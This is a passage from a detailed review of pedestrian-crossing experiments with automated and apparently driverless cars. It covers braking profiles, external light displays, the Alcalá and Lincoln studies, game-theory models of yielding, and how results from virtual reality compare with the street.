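When a display announced that the car would yield, people were more willing to cross if the car braked gently or early than if it braked aggressively or not at all. The early and aggressive patterns had the same braking rate, approach speed and stopping place, so hard braking alone cannot explain why people were less willing to cross in the aggressive pattern. People probably responded to how fast the car was still going when it got close. In the early pattern, the car rolled slowly for the last 24 m, which also gave people more time.

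Dey and colleagues found the display most useful when the car was slow enough not to be an obvious threat but fast enough to leave doubt about whether it would stop. When the display contradicted the car's movement, people relied on the movement.

Lau and colleagues had people walk across a 5.2 m wide test road. Their car approached at 30 km/h and stopped 7.5 m away, braking either from 27.5 m at 1.73 m/s² or from 20 m at 2.77 m/s². Participants wore ear muffs so they could not hear the electric car slowing down. They started crossing sooner when a light band pulsed to show that the car was yielding than when it shone steadily or was off. With the pulsing light, they also trusted the car more and rated its behaviour as safer if it braked early.

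Pedestrians' starting times with early and late braking are not directly comparable, because Lau and colleagues measured them from the moment the car began to brake, and the car took 4.8 s to stop when it braked early but 3.0 s when it braked late.

### A human foot on the brake

Human drivers cannot repeat a braking pattern exactly. The driver in the German study practised extensively and had a speed limiter, but small errors matter. Starting to brake 0.3 s late at 30 km/h means starting 2.5 m closer to the pedestrian. To stop at the same place, the driver has to brake at about 1.98 m/s² instead of 1.73 m/s², which is almost a quarter of the way to the late-braking condition.

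Random errors like these make small effects harder to detect, so they weaken findings of no difference. A systematic error could create a difference or hide one. A hidden driver who steers with a joystick or looks through fabric may brake more cautiously than they would at an ordinary wheel, so pedestrians would be reacting to a change in the car's motion as well as to the apparent absence of a driver. Joost de Winter, a member of Rodríguez Palmeiro's thesis committee, obtained speed data from the videos of the Delft experiment, which can be used to check for such a change.

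A hidden driver can also see the pedestrian. If the driver brakes a little more for someone who hesitates, the pedestrian's behaviour partly causes the braking that researchers use to explain that behaviour. At Stanford, the coordinator timed the car's approach to match each person's walking.

A convincing disguise does not make a human driver brake like a computer. Rothenbücher and colleagues knew of no industry standard for how self-driving cars drive, and they trained their driver to accelerate in a way that would attract attention. The driving style matters less when comparing a visible driver with a hidden one, provided the car moves the same way in both conditions. But to measure how pedestrians respond to a particular braking rate, the experimenter has to set that rate and reproduce it for each person, which is easier when a computer controls the brakes.

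## The Alcalá crosswalk experiment with a self-driving car

At the University of Alcalá, near Madrid, Izquierdo and colleagues modified a production car for computer control and tracked its position with high-precision GPS. The car started braking at the same distance from the crosswalk for every participant, regardless of how they behaved. Participants physically walked across in front of it.

Pedestrians crossed with the car farther away when it braked gently than when it braked aggressively. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that gentle braking makes people decide earlier. But a car that brakes early is farther away at any given moment, so people who wait the same time before stepping out will still do so at different distances. A second paper from the same group includes timings, which help show whether people crossed sooner or only at a greater distance from the car.

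### Five runs for each pedestrian

The participants were 18 men and 14 women with an average age of about 40, recruited from university staff, friends and relatives. The crosswalk was on a single-lane campus road with little traffic. Each participant waited on the pavement with their back to the road. When the car reached a set point, a member of staff asked them to turn around and walk towards the crosswalk, where they chose whether to cross or wait.

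In the first run, the car drove past without stopping, so that participants would believe it might not yield. It stopped in the other four, but the researchers did not tell participants this. The car approached at 30 km/h and braked either gently (from 40 m, at 0.86 m/s²) or aggressively (from 20 m, at 1.73 m/s²). Each participant experienced each braking style once with an external display and once without, in random order. The display was a strip of lights on the front bumper that was red while the car cruised and turned green when it started to brake. Participants knew that green meant the car had detected something and was reacting to it, but not that it would stop.

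The car carried a safety driver at the wheel, a supervisor in the back and another participant in the front passenger seat. The researchers told pedestrians that the safety driver was there for legal reasons and would intervene only in an emergency. In a December 2023 version of the paper, Izquierdo and colleagues add that the sun visor hid the safety driver from view.

Participants came in pairs and swapped roles, so half of them had already ridden in the car through all the runs before they faced it on foot. These participants had felt it stop four times out of five, which may have made them less likely to expect it to drive on. The researchers found no difference between the two groups in how far away the car was when they crossed, but with about 16 people in each group, they could have detected only a large difference. In one of the four conditions, those who had ridden first reported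 more confidence in the questionnaires that the car would yield.

### From video frame to distance, speed and solid angle

A camera in the car filmed the pedestrian while the car logged its position and speed. The researchers found the crossing event in the video, took the car's distance d and speed at that moment from the log, and used them to calculate the time to collision (TTC).

They also calculated how large the car looked. The solid angle Ω is the two-dimensional counterpart of the visual angle and measures how much of the pedestrian's field of view the car fills, in steradians (sr). For a car of height H, width W and length L, and a pedestrian standing a distance D to the side of the lane's centre, the calculation has three steps:

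α = arctan(D/d)

d′ = d/cos α

Ω = H(W cos α + L sin α)/d′²

The first step gives the angle between the car's direction of travel and the line to the pedestrian, and the second gives the straight-line distance. The third divides the area of the car's front and side that the pedestrian sees by the square of that distance to get Ω. The rate at which Ω grows is a measure of looming.

In the trial Izquierdo and colleagues use as an example, the pedestrian turned, walked to the crosswalk, hesitated and waited. The pedestrian entered the lane when the car was 8 m away and moving at 17 km/h, a TTC of 1.7 s. The researchers report that the solid angle was then 0.5 sr and growing by 0.45 sr per second.

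These solid angles look too large. For a car 1.5 m high, 1.8 m wide and 4.3 m long, the formula gives at most about 0.11 sr at 8 m, whatever the viewing angle. If the error is a constant factor, it does not affect comparisons between the conditions. However, it undermines the researchers' remark that this pedestrian crossed 0.6 s after the growth rate passed a threshold for reacting to a moving object. They also quote that threshold in radians per second but apply it in steradians per second, which is a different quantity.

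The timing in this illustration is doubtful too. The published paper places the start of braking 1.2 s before the crossing event. Slowing from 30 to 17 km/h in that time would require a deceleration of 3.0 m/s², far more than either programmed rate. In the 2023 version's illustration, the car slows to 14 km/h in 2.3 s, a deceleration of 1.9 m/s², which is close to the aggressive profile.

Each crossing provides only one independent piece of information, the moment the person entered the lane, because the five measures are all tied to distance. The solid angle depends only on distance, since the car's size and the pedestrian's position are fixed. Speed, TTC and looming also follow from distance once the braking profile is known.

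### What people did and what they answered

With or without the display, people entered the lane with the car farther away when it braked gently than when it braked aggressively. The gently braking car was also moving faster at that moment and had a longer time to collision (TTC). The display increased the distance further under gentle braking, but made no significant difference to distance or speed under aggressive braking.

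After each run, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they had been that the car would stop and yield. They also rated the braking on a scale from "too conservative" through "adequate" to "too aggressive". The averages and counts below are calculated from the 32 participants' published answers.

| Condition | Average confidence | Median confidence | Braking on the conservative side | Braking adequate | Braking on the aggressive side |
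|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, no display | 5.3 | 5 | 18 | 14 | 0 |
| Aggressive, no display | 4.7 | 4 | 0 | 21 | 11 |
| Gentle, display | 6.2 | 6 | 19 | 13 | 0 |
| Aggressive, display | 5.3 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 11 |

The display raised people's stated confidence with both kinds of braking, while gentle braking raised it significantly only when the display was on. Stated confidence did not always match crossing behavior. Without the display, braking style changed where people crossed but had no significant effect on their stated confidence. When the car braked aggressively, the display raised their stated confidence but did not change where they crossed.

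### Crossing farther away or crossing sooner

Izquierdo and colleagues reason that if the car is farther away at the crossing event, the pedestrian crossed earlier and therefore decided earlier. This holds when comparing crossings in front of cars that brake in the same way, because those cars reach any given distance at the same time. With gentle braking, the display therefore did lead pedestrians to cross earlier. The reasoning fails when the cars brake differently, as the table shows.

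| Time since the 40 m mark | Gentle: distance | Aggressive: distance | Gentle: speed | Aggressive: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 25.1 m | 23.3 m | 24 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 3 s | 18.9 m | 15.3 m | 21 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 4 s | 13.6 m | 8.9 m | 18 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 4.8 s | 10.0 m | 5.0 m | 15 km/h | 15 km/h |
| 6 s | 5.6 m | 1.3 m | 11 km/h | 8 km/h |

A pedestrian who ignored the car, turned around when told to and entered the lane 3 s later would still cross nearly 4 m farther from the gently braking car. This built-in difference is largest at 4.8 s, when it reaches 5 m. The average distances would have to differ by more than 5 m to show, on their own, that people crossed sooner in front of the gently braking car.

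The same comparison works for single crossings. Someone who enters the lane when the aggressively braking car is 10 m away enters 3.8 s after the car passes the 40 m mark. At that time, the gently braking car is still 14.6 m away, so a person would cross sooner in front of it only by entering when it is more than 14.6 m away. The researchers' analysis would count entering at 12 m as an earlier crossing than the one at 10 m, although it happened later.

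TTC has the same weakness. Once both cars are braking, the gently braking car always has 2.4 s more left before it arrives, and its TTC is 1.2 s longer. TTC at the crossing event would therefore be longer for that car even if people stepped out at the same time for both cars.

The car's speed when people entered the lane is more informative. During the first 4.8 s after the 40 m mark, the gently braking car is never faster than the aggressively braking one, and after that it is always faster until both have stopped. People entered the lane at a higher car speed when the braking was gentle. Anyone who stepped out while the aggressively braking car still had more than 5 m to go before stopping must therefore have crossed sooner in front of the gently braking one. People who waited longer could have entered at a higher car speed without crossing any sooner. The speeds suggest that gentle braking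 saved time for pedestrians who crossed early, but they do not show this for those who waited until the car had almost stopped.

### The timings from the second paper

Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural Gap Assessment of Human-Vehicle Interaction in Real and Virtual Reality-Based Scenarios*, measured distance and time at a crosswalk on the same campus. Their 18 participants, aged 24 to 62, faced the same two braking profiles and the same kind of light strip. They describe the street runs as part of the group's field study, so some of the data may overlap with the data from the 32 people, and the paper should not count as an independent replication.

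The participants turned around when the car was about 40 m away. Parked cars and plants blocked their view, so they had to take two or three steps before they could see the approaching car. The researchers also measured crossing initiation time, which in this experiment ended when the participant decided to cross.

The researchers timed each pedestrian's decision to cross by the person's movement, not by when the person entered the lane. If the pedestrian had stopped, they used the first frame that showed movement into the crosswalk. If the pedestrian had only slowed down, they used the frame in which the person sped up again. If the pedestrian kept walking at the same pace, they used the moment the person saw the car. The camera recorded ten frames per second, so a car at 30 km/h moves about 0.8 m between frames.

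This table shows the statistically significant differences in the street.

| Comparison | Distance at the decision | Crossing initiation time | Feeling of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle and aggressive, both without display | Greater with gentle | No significant difference | Safer with gentle |
| Gentle and aggressive, both with display | Greater with gentle | Shorter with gentle | Safer with gentle |
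| Display and no display, both gentle | Greater with display | Shorter with display | Safer with display |
| Display and no display, both aggressive | No significant difference | No significant difference | Safer with display |
| Gentle without display and aggressive with display | Greater with gentle | Shorter with aggressive | No significant difference |

Without the display, people decided to cross when the gently braking car was farther away, but they did not start significantly sooner. This would happen if they stepped out at about the same time either way and the gently braking car was farther away at that moment. But with only 18 people, the experiment could have missed a real difference of a few tenths of a second. The clock also started at a slightly different moment for each person, depending on when they saw the car.

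With the display on, pedestrians did cross sooner when the car braked gently than when it braked aggressively. This may be because the display turned green only after the car had covered 30% of its braking distance, about 1.6 s after the 40 m mark with gentle braking and 3.2 s with aggressive braking. Pedestrians who waited for the green light therefore had to wait twice as long when the car braked aggressively.

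The last row of the table shows most clearly that distance cannot be used as a substitute for time. People took longer to start crossing in front of a gently braking car without a display than in front of an aggressively braking car with one, yet the gently braking car was farther away when they decided. For example, if someone starts crossing 4.5 s after the gently braking car passes the 40 m mark, the car is 11.3 m away, but if they start 4 s after the aggressively braking car passes it, that car is 8.9 m away.

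Martín Serrano and colleagues use the distances in this comparison to argue that pedestrians in the street give more weight to a car's motion than to its display, but the times would support the opposite conclusion. Neither measure is a fair test, because the car's movement affects distance and the display's signal comes at a different time with each braking profile.

The way people walked also suggests that the display influenced them considerably. In the four seconds that the researchers analysed around the decision, people without the display took an average of 2.5 strides in front of the gently braking car and 2.3 in front of the aggressively braking one. With the display, they took 3.3 and 2.9. On average, the display added about 0.7 strides and gentle braking about 0.3, probably because people paused less. People also spent less time looking at the car when the display was on, whichever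 way the car braked.

Crossing sooner shortens the wait for the pedestrian and the car, while crossing at a greater distance leaves more room for error. If a pedestrian enters the lane at the same moment in both cases, and both cars are already braking, the gently braking car will take 2.4 s longer to arrive. Gentle braking therefore makes the crossing safer even if people step out no earlier or later, much as early braking did in the Leeds simulator.

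### Why answers and crossings disagreed

In the trials without the display, the disagreement is partly statistical. Average confidence was 5.3 with gentle braking and 4.7 with aggressive braking. Izquierdo and colleagues called this difference significant in the 2023 version. For the published paper, they added a Bonferroni correction, a stricter threshold that guards against chance findings when researchers make many comparisons, and the difference was no longer significant.

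Gentle braking probably does raise confidence somewhat without a display, as other results from the group also point to a real difference. In a preliminary report, *Human-vehicle interaction for autonomous vehicles in crosswalk scenarios*, Izquierdo (2023) found that pedestrians felt safer with either gentle braking or the display. The 18 people in the second paper felt safer with gentle braking even when the display was off, although the question they answered was about safety, not whether the car would yield.

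The difference in crossing distance remained significant after the same correction, but the car's motion alone adds as much as 5 m to that difference, even when people behave identically. No comparable effect separates the two sets of confidence ratings. The significant result for distance and the non-significant one for confidence therefore do not show that braking affected people's behaviour more strongly than it affected their opinions.

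The second disagreement, over the display on an aggressively braking car, is harder to explain. Median confidence rose from 4 to 6 with the display, and 21 of the 32 participants said it had improved their confidence at least "quite a lot", but participants did not cross at a significantly greater distance. Izquierdo and colleagues suggest that the risk people perceive in the car's motion affects their decision more than the display does. Dey and colleagues had likewise found that people relied on a car's motion when the display contradicted it.

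Another possible explanation is the timing of the light. According to the main paper, the strip turned green as soon as the car began to brake. If these pedestrians also turned around when the car was about 40 m away, they would have seen green almost at once when it braked gently, but red for the first 2.4 s when it braked aggressively. With aggressive braking, the display may therefore have first discouraged people from crossing and then encouraged them. Turning the light green at the same distance for both kinds of braking would show whether the car's motion influences pedestrians more than the display does.

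People gave their ratings after the run, when they had seen both the green light and the car stopping. They could have found the light reassuring in hindsight without having acted on it at the time. They had been shown all three states of the display beforehand, so they knew the researchers were interested in it, and this may have made their answers more favourable. A person can also be confident that a car will yield and still prefer to wait until it has slowed down.

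The display may also have affected crossings more than the distances show. In front of the aggressively braking car, people entered the lane at a significantly shorter TTC when the display was on. The green light may have led them to accept a tighter crossing. Alternatively, more people may have waited until the car had almost stopped when the display was off. If a car stops a little short of the pedestrian's path, its TTC rises steeply just before it stops, so a few crossings at that moment would raise the average considerably. Either way, the display would have changed what people did.

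Izquierdo and colleagues found that the display had a significant effect on distance with gentle braking but not with aggressive braking. They did not directly test whether the effect depends on how the car brakes, and this pattern of results can occur even if the true effects are similar. It is therefore less certain that the display helps only with gentle braking than that it helps with gentle braking at all.

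### Mild braking by a car that always stopped

The aggressive braking in this experiment was mild. Lau and colleagues used the same rate, 1.73 m/s², for early braking, and Dey and colleagues called a higher rate, 2.4 m/s², gentle. Izquierdo and colleagues describe both of their braking profiles as extremely conservative for safety. With the display off, 21 of the 32 pedestrians called the aggressive braking adequate, and the other 11 found it only "somewhat aggressive". As passengers in the same condition, 24 of the 32 placed it on the aggressive side, so the aggressiveness was easier to notice from inside the car than from the kerb.

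More than half of the pedestrians thought the gentle braking was at least somewhat too conservative. The experiment therefore compared braking that many people found needlessly cautious with braking that most found normal. Its results do not show how people would respond to a car that brakes at 3 or 5 m/s², or whether a display could reassure them in that situation.

Every participant who crossed did so in front of a car that stopped. The first run showed them that it might drive past, but in the second paper's version of that run they only had to turn and watch. The car then yielded four times in a row. By the end of the main experiment, 24 of the 32 participants were more confident about meeting such a car on foot than at the start, and only one was less confident. Random ordering kept this growing trust from favouring one condition, but the average results still come from people who were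 getting used to a car that kept yielding. Pedestrians may wait longer the first time they meet a driverless car, and may step out earlier if they meet such cars every day.

The safety driver probably had less effect on the comparisons, because a person sat at the wheel in every run. But the experiment cannot show how people respond to an empty driver's seat. Pedestrians knew that someone could brake in an emergency, so they may have taken more risks than they would have with nobody on board.

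The setting was also simple, with one car approaching in one lane at a marked crosswalk on sunny days, and only adults took part. Izquierdo and colleagues expect the light strip to be easier to see at night or in rain, when a car's distance and speed may be harder to judge, so the strip could matter more in those conditions. In bright daylight, two people missed it when the car braked gently and one missed it when the car braked aggressively.

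## Experiments with shuttles and with a vehicle that may not yield

The car at Alcalá always approached at the same speed and stopped at the same place. In July and August 2026, researchers from Chemnitz University of Technology and Technische Universität Berlin varied both with an automated shuttle on the Chemnitz campus. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports tests at the University of Lincoln in England of a small vehicle that sometimes does not give way. Such a vehicle is of interest because pedestrians may learn to take advantage of cars that always stop.

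### Speed, braking and stopping place in Chemnitz

In one of the Chemnitz studies, the shuttle approached people at different speeds while the researchers simulated three operating modes: automated, manual and teleoperated (driven remotely by a person). Participants rated the encounter and their intention to cross. They generally found the encounter safe and comfortable, according to *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), an announcement on the German science news service idw. At higher speeds they felt slightly less safe and comfortable but rated the encounter as more efficient, perhaps because a faster shuttle passes sooner.

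The operating mode made no significant difference in the Chemnitz study, but in the 2021 virtual reality experiment by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues, people rated crossing as less safe when the driver's seat was empty. *Predictors of cyclists' and pedestrians' behavior in interactions with turning automated vehicles* (2025), a Wizard of Oz study in real traffic, found that whether a vehicle appeared to be automated affected how long people took to cross and how they moved their heads, although the vehicle's motion was particularly decisive. The Chemnitz result concerns what people felt and intended, so it does not rule out such changes in behaviour.

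The other Chemnitz study varied the shuttle's braking profile and where it stopped, and both substantially influenced how people perceived the encounter. A shuttle that stops farther away has to brake harder or start braking earlier, so interpreting these effects requires knowing what else changed. The researchers reported the results as preliminary and without effect sizes, so it is too early to say which braking profile is best.

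### A game of chicken, one step at a time

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. The one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves, they crash. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) adapted this game in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* to model a vehicle and a pedestrian whose paths cross. Sequential Chicken, as the model is called, divides each path into boxes and time into turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously choose to go slow (one box) or fast (two boxes). If both end up within the last two boxes before the crossing point, they collide.

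The model values everything in seconds. Going slow costs time, and a collision costs as many seconds as a person would give up to avoid it. If the vehicle is y boxes from the crossing point and the pedestrian is x boxes away, the value v(y, x) of the situation depends on the four situations that can follow:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle slow | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
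| Vehicle fast | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

Each entry in the table gives the expected result for each side. The value of the current situation is the pair of results expected at the table's Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. A computer starts from the situations next to the crossing point, whose outcomes are known, and works outwards.

If both sides are n boxes away and have the same costs, the equilibrium is simple enough to derive by hand. Let L(n) be the expected loss in seconds, h the time lost by one slow turn and p the chance that the other side goes slow. Going fast loses something only if the other side goes fast too, so it costs (1 − p)·L(n−2) on average. Going slow costs h + p·L(n−1). At the equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

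p = (L(n−2) − h) / (L(n−1) + L(n−2)).

At one or two boxes a collision is certain, so L is the full collision cost. In the Lincoln experiment, a pedestrian's box was 0.2 m long and a fast walker covered about two boxes per second, so a slow turn cost about half a second. The formula then gives these chances of slowing down in any one turn:

| Pedestrian's distance from the crossing point | Collision costs 3 s | Collision costs 100 s |
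|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.5% | 7% |
| 3 m | 3% | 28% |
| 2 m | 14% | 55% |
| 1 m | 39% | 59% |

Far from the crossing point, both sides can keep going because they still have many turns left to yield. As they get closer, keeping going becomes riskier and each side becomes more likely to yield. People yield from farther away when a collision would be worse for them. But the chance of yielding never reaches 100%, so each side always has some reason to fear that the other will keep going. Once one side yields and the other does not, the game is decided and both go fast.

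### The Lincoln experiment

The Lincoln vehicle, OpenPodcar2, carries one passenger and has a top speed of 0.2 m/s (0.7 km/h). Every half second, it estimated whether it and the pedestrian would reach the crossing point at about the same time. If so, it chose randomly between full and half speed, using the model's probabilities. The model has no option to stop. For safety, an experimenter sat in the vehicle and held down a switch that cut power to the motors when released.

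The 27 participants each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times and could then leave, which gave them a reason to hurry. They had to place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to about 0.4 m/s, less than a third of normal walking speed. Soni and Fox told them that the vehicle would either let them pass or try to pass in front of them. If the experimenter had to stop the vehicle for safety, the participant would count as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

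Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 involved a conflict, or about one per crossing. The pedestrian went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. The experimenter started the vehicle closer after the pedestrian had gone first and farther away after the vehicle had. This pushed the results towards an even split, so the percentages do not show which side had the advantage.

Hardly any pedestrians had slowed down by the time they were 4 m from the crossing point, but nearly all slowed down eventually if the vehicle did not yield first. The model matched this rise best with a collision cost of 3 s. It fitted less well in the last metre, where it predicted that only about half of pedestrians would yield but almost all did. Few people got that far before either side yielded.

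A rise in yielding at close range is not strong evidence that people reason strategically, because someone who simply slows down when a vehicle is near would produce a similar curve. Soni and Fox did not test a model of that kind, but they acknowledge that other models may fit better.

### What a collision cost of 3 seconds means

Nobody would risk being hit by a car to save 3 s, and Soni and Fox expect that people would give up millions of seconds to avoid a real collision. Earlier experiments with this model also found that people put a surprisingly low value on avoiding a collision. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) describes laboratory studies in which people played Sequential Chicken and researchers fitted a single parameter to their choices. A collision could not hurt anyone in those games or in later virtual reality versions.

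At Lincoln, a collision at 0.2 m/s would hardly have hurt a participant, and the participants knew that someone could stop the vehicle. The experimenter made three emergency stops. All three participants involved said that they were deliberately testing the experimenter and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. Soni and Fox also suggest that the 3 s may partly reflect the discomfort of having a vehicle come too close, since the model does not distinguish near misses from collisions.

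Two features of the model could have lowered the estimated collision cost further. First, the formula depends only on the ratio of the collision cost to the time lost by yielding. A vehicle moving at 0.2 m/s takes 5 s to cover each metre of its own length, so a pedestrian who let it pass may have lost far more than the assumed half second. If the pedestrian actually lost 5 s, the same behaviour would imply a collision cost of 30 s. Second, the vehicle was programmed with a collision cost of 100 s, so it tended to yield earlier than the pedestrians did. People who noticed this could safely keep going for longer, which would make them seem less afraid of a collision than they were.

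The distances at which people yielded do not apply to a street. At a TTC of 5 s, the Lincoln vehicle was only 1 m away, whereas a car at 30 km/h would be 42 m away. The experiment also provides little evidence about braking style, because the vehicle gave way only by slowing from 0.2 to 0.1 m/s. It shows that researchers can safely let people negotiate with a real vehicle that may not yield, but only by removing most of the danger that makes people yield in traffic.

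### Cars that always stop

Soni and Fox built their vehicle to address a problem that Millard-Ball analysed with game theory in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers, even when they have priority, because the driver may be drunk or distracted and the pedestrian has more to lose. They would not have this worry about a driverless car that reliably obeys the law. Millard-Ball wrote in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that pedestrians could then cross "with impunity", and that city traffic might slow to a crawl.

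The argument holds only if pedestrians know which cars are driverless, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. This is difficult while most cars still have human drivers. The car also has to see the pedestrian in time and have enough room to stop. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², a car needs about 7 m to stop from 30 km/h and 19 m from 50 km/h, plus the distance it travels before the brakes respond. The critical gaps of Petzoldt's students were about 30 and 41 m at these speeds. Someone who trusted the car to brake could therefore step out when it was much closer, but would still have to judge its distance and speed, and a mistake would be more dangerous.

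People might learn to cross sooner once a car is visibly braking, which saves time for everyone, or they might learn to step out in front of a car that has not started to brake, to force it to stop. Millard-Ball predicts only the second behaviour. In the Leeds headset experiment, people learned to cross while the car was braking, but the share who crossed before it braked did not change.

### Evidence from repeated encounters

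*Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions* (Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio, 2022) is the most direct attempt to test the prediction in virtual reality. Eighteen people faced an endless stream of driverless cars travelling at 50 km/h, at most 40 m apart. Every car signalled that it would not yield, but made an emergency stop if someone stepped out. The researchers told participants that the cars had emergency brakes and that whether a car stopped was random.

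Participants forced a car to make an emergency stop in all 54 runs. Their average time on the pavement fell from 25.1 s in the first run to 17.9 s in the third, and their trust in the cars rose. However, the gaps lasted less than 3 s and the traffic never ended, so the only way to complete the task was to step out in front of a car. When asked what they would do in reality, 11 people said they would wait and 5 said they would cross. The experiment shows that people quickly get used to forcing virtual cars to stop when they have no alternative, but not how many would choose to do so.

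In other experiments, people became quicker to cross or more trusting, but the results did not show that they exploited the cars. In *Over time and under pressure* (2026), 30 people crossed in front of virtual automated vehicles in two sessions. In the second, they started crossing 31% earlier, spent 59% less time looking at the vehicle and had 56% fewer stress-related skin responses. Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues (2024) found that repeated encounters with cars that had external displays increased trust and perceived safety. Participants at Alcalá grew more confident as the car kept yielding. Some of these changes may have come from getting used to the headset or the task.

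A field experiment in Darmstadt suggests that getting used to the task affects when people feel safe to cross. For *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles*, Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth (2022) invited people to three sessions within five days and analysed the answers of 17 of them. A car approached at 20 km/h, with the driver either visible or hidden in a seat costume. It either kept its speed or began to brake 22 m away, at an average of 0.55 m/s². Participants held down a button while they felt safe to cross. The table shows how much of the car's approach, from 40 m to 2 m away, they felt was safe for crossing.

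| Car | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden driver, braking | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| Visible driver, braking | 70% | 80% | 84% |
| Hidden driver, constant speed | 49% | 47% | 49% |
| Visible driver, constant speed | 46% | 47% | 48% |

The only significant increase was for the braking car with a visible driver. In each session, participants saw this car before the one that seemed driverless, so the first score was probably low because they were unfamiliar with the task. When the car kept its speed, people remained as cautious as before. This counts against the idea that experience makes people careless about a car's motion, but the apparently driverless car braked in only half of its approaches, so participants could not have learned that it always stops.

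*Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022) reports how ordinary passers-by behaved around driverless shuttle pods that ran at 15 km/h through a shared space in London. Of 66 people who wanted to cross as a pod approached, 48% crossed in front of it, 41% walked around behind it and 11% waited. About half of those who crossed in front did so when the pod was 10 m away or less, a distance it would cover in 2.4 s at that speed. In a separate survey before the trial, 267 people who lived or worked in the area rated pedestrians as no less at risk around driverless vehicles than around human drivers.

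Hulse concludes that Millard-Ball's prediction "was not borne out". The evidence is less clear for crossings. The 89% who did not wait is higher than the 60% to 65% in earlier studies of human-driven vehicles, but those studies took place elsewhere and with other vehicles. People gave way more often when they met a pod head-on, and 95% moved aside. One man deliberately stayed in front of a pod, which had to follow him slowly until he let it pass. Some people have since tested robotaxis in ordinary traffic in a similar way. Hulse warns that behaviour may change as people gain experience, and a trial of a few weeks is too short to test this.

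### Firmness without danger

If pedestrians learn to exploit cars that always stop, one response is to make the cars less predictable. In Sequential Chicken, a car keeps its bargaining power only if there is some chance that it will not yield. Few people would accept a car that deliberately risks hitting someone, and such a car would also break the law where pedestrians have priority. Drawing on work by Camara and Fox (2022) and others, Soni and Fox therefore suggest that a car could instead make people uncomfortable by entering their personal space. This penalty is much smaller than a collision but can occur far more often, so it might deter people without injuring them.

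Braking style is one way to put this into practice. A car could hold its speed for longer and stop closer to the pedestrian while always keeping enough room to stop. The aggressively braking car at Alcalá held its speed for longer and still stopped at the line. The Chemnitz finding that braking profile and stopping place both affect how people perceive an encounter suggests that a car can appear more or less accommodating without any display.

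However, braking late and firmly may delay the car. In the Leeds simulator, people who had not crossed early tended to wait until a late-braking car had stopped completely, so the car may have to stand still for longer. Firm braking would also unsettle every pedestrian, including those who were not trying to take advantage of the car. A car could reserve firm braking for when someone steps out without priority, but it would have to recognise such cases reliably.

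The deterrent may also wear off. A pedestrian who has seen a car brake late and stop many times knows that it will stop, so only discomfort still deters them. In *Over time and under pressure*, stress responses dropped between two sessions, which suggests that this discomfort can fade too. Testing this would require exposing people to firm and gentle braking over many encounters and counting how often they step out before the car slows, which none of these experiments did.

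## The same crossing in the street and in virtual reality

Most of the experiments on speed and braking used virtual cars. To find out whether their results hold in the street, researchers give people the same task in both settings and compare their behaviour. A simulator has absolute validity if people behave the same in it as in the street, with the same distances and times. It has relative validity if only the pattern is the same, for example if people cross at a greater distance from a gently braking car in both settings. Relative validity is enough for choosing between two braking styles, but not for deciding how many metres before a crosswalk a car should start to brake.

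### The Alcalá crosswalk and its digital copy

The 18 people who faced the self-driving car in the second Alcalá study also faced a virtual copy of it. Martín Serrano and colleagues rebuilt the crosswalk in a driving simulator with the same dimensions and obstructed view. Participants wore a headset and motion sensors, saw a virtual body that moved with their own, and crossed by walking in an 8 by 3 m space. The virtual car approached and braked like the real one, with its light strip on or off.

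Without the display, participants decided to cross when the virtual car was significantly closer than the real car had been, whether it braked gently or aggressively. The two cars moved identically, so a shorter distance here also means a later decision. This does not hold when comparing gentle with aggressive braking. With the display on, the average distances were also shorter in virtual reality, but not significantly. In all four conditions, participants spent more time looking at the virtual car than at the real one, mainly because they kept watching it while they walked.

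A simulator can shift every distance and still rank the conditions correctly. The next table shows which effects were statistically significant in each setting.

| Effect | Street | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking increases distance, display off | Yes | Yes |
| Gentle braking increases distance, display on | Yes | Yes |
| Gentle braking makes people start sooner, display on | Yes | No |
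| Gentle braking makes people feel safer, display off | Yes | No |
| Display increases distance, gentle braking | Yes | Yes |
| Display increases distance, aggressive braking | No | Yes |
| Display makes people start sooner, aggressive braking | No | Yes |

The first two matches are weaker evidence for the simulator than they seem, because part of the difference in distance comes from the car's motion alone, and any simulator that copies the motion will reproduce it. The car's motion alone does not produce any part of braking's effects on starting time or the feeling of safety, and the two such effects in the table did not appear in virtual reality.

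Martín Serrano and colleagues conclude that people rely more on the display in virtual reality than in the street. In virtual reality, people even felt safer in front of an aggressively braking car with the display than in front of a gently braking car without it. But they may simply have seen the virtual strip better, since the real one was in bright sunlight. The researchers suggest adjusting the virtual strip's brightness to match the real one.

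The way people walked does not fit this conclusion either. Around the moment of decision, the display added 0.3 to 0.4 strides in virtual reality, about half as many as in the street, so by this measure it influenced the virtual crossing less.

### Four tests in one number

To measure the behavioural gap, Martín Serrano and colleagues tested four signs of greater caution in virtual reality: a shorter distance at the decision, a longer crossing initiation time, a weaker feeling of safety and an impression of more aggressive braking. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the settings did not really differ. Fisher's method combines k of them into

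X = −2·(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ).

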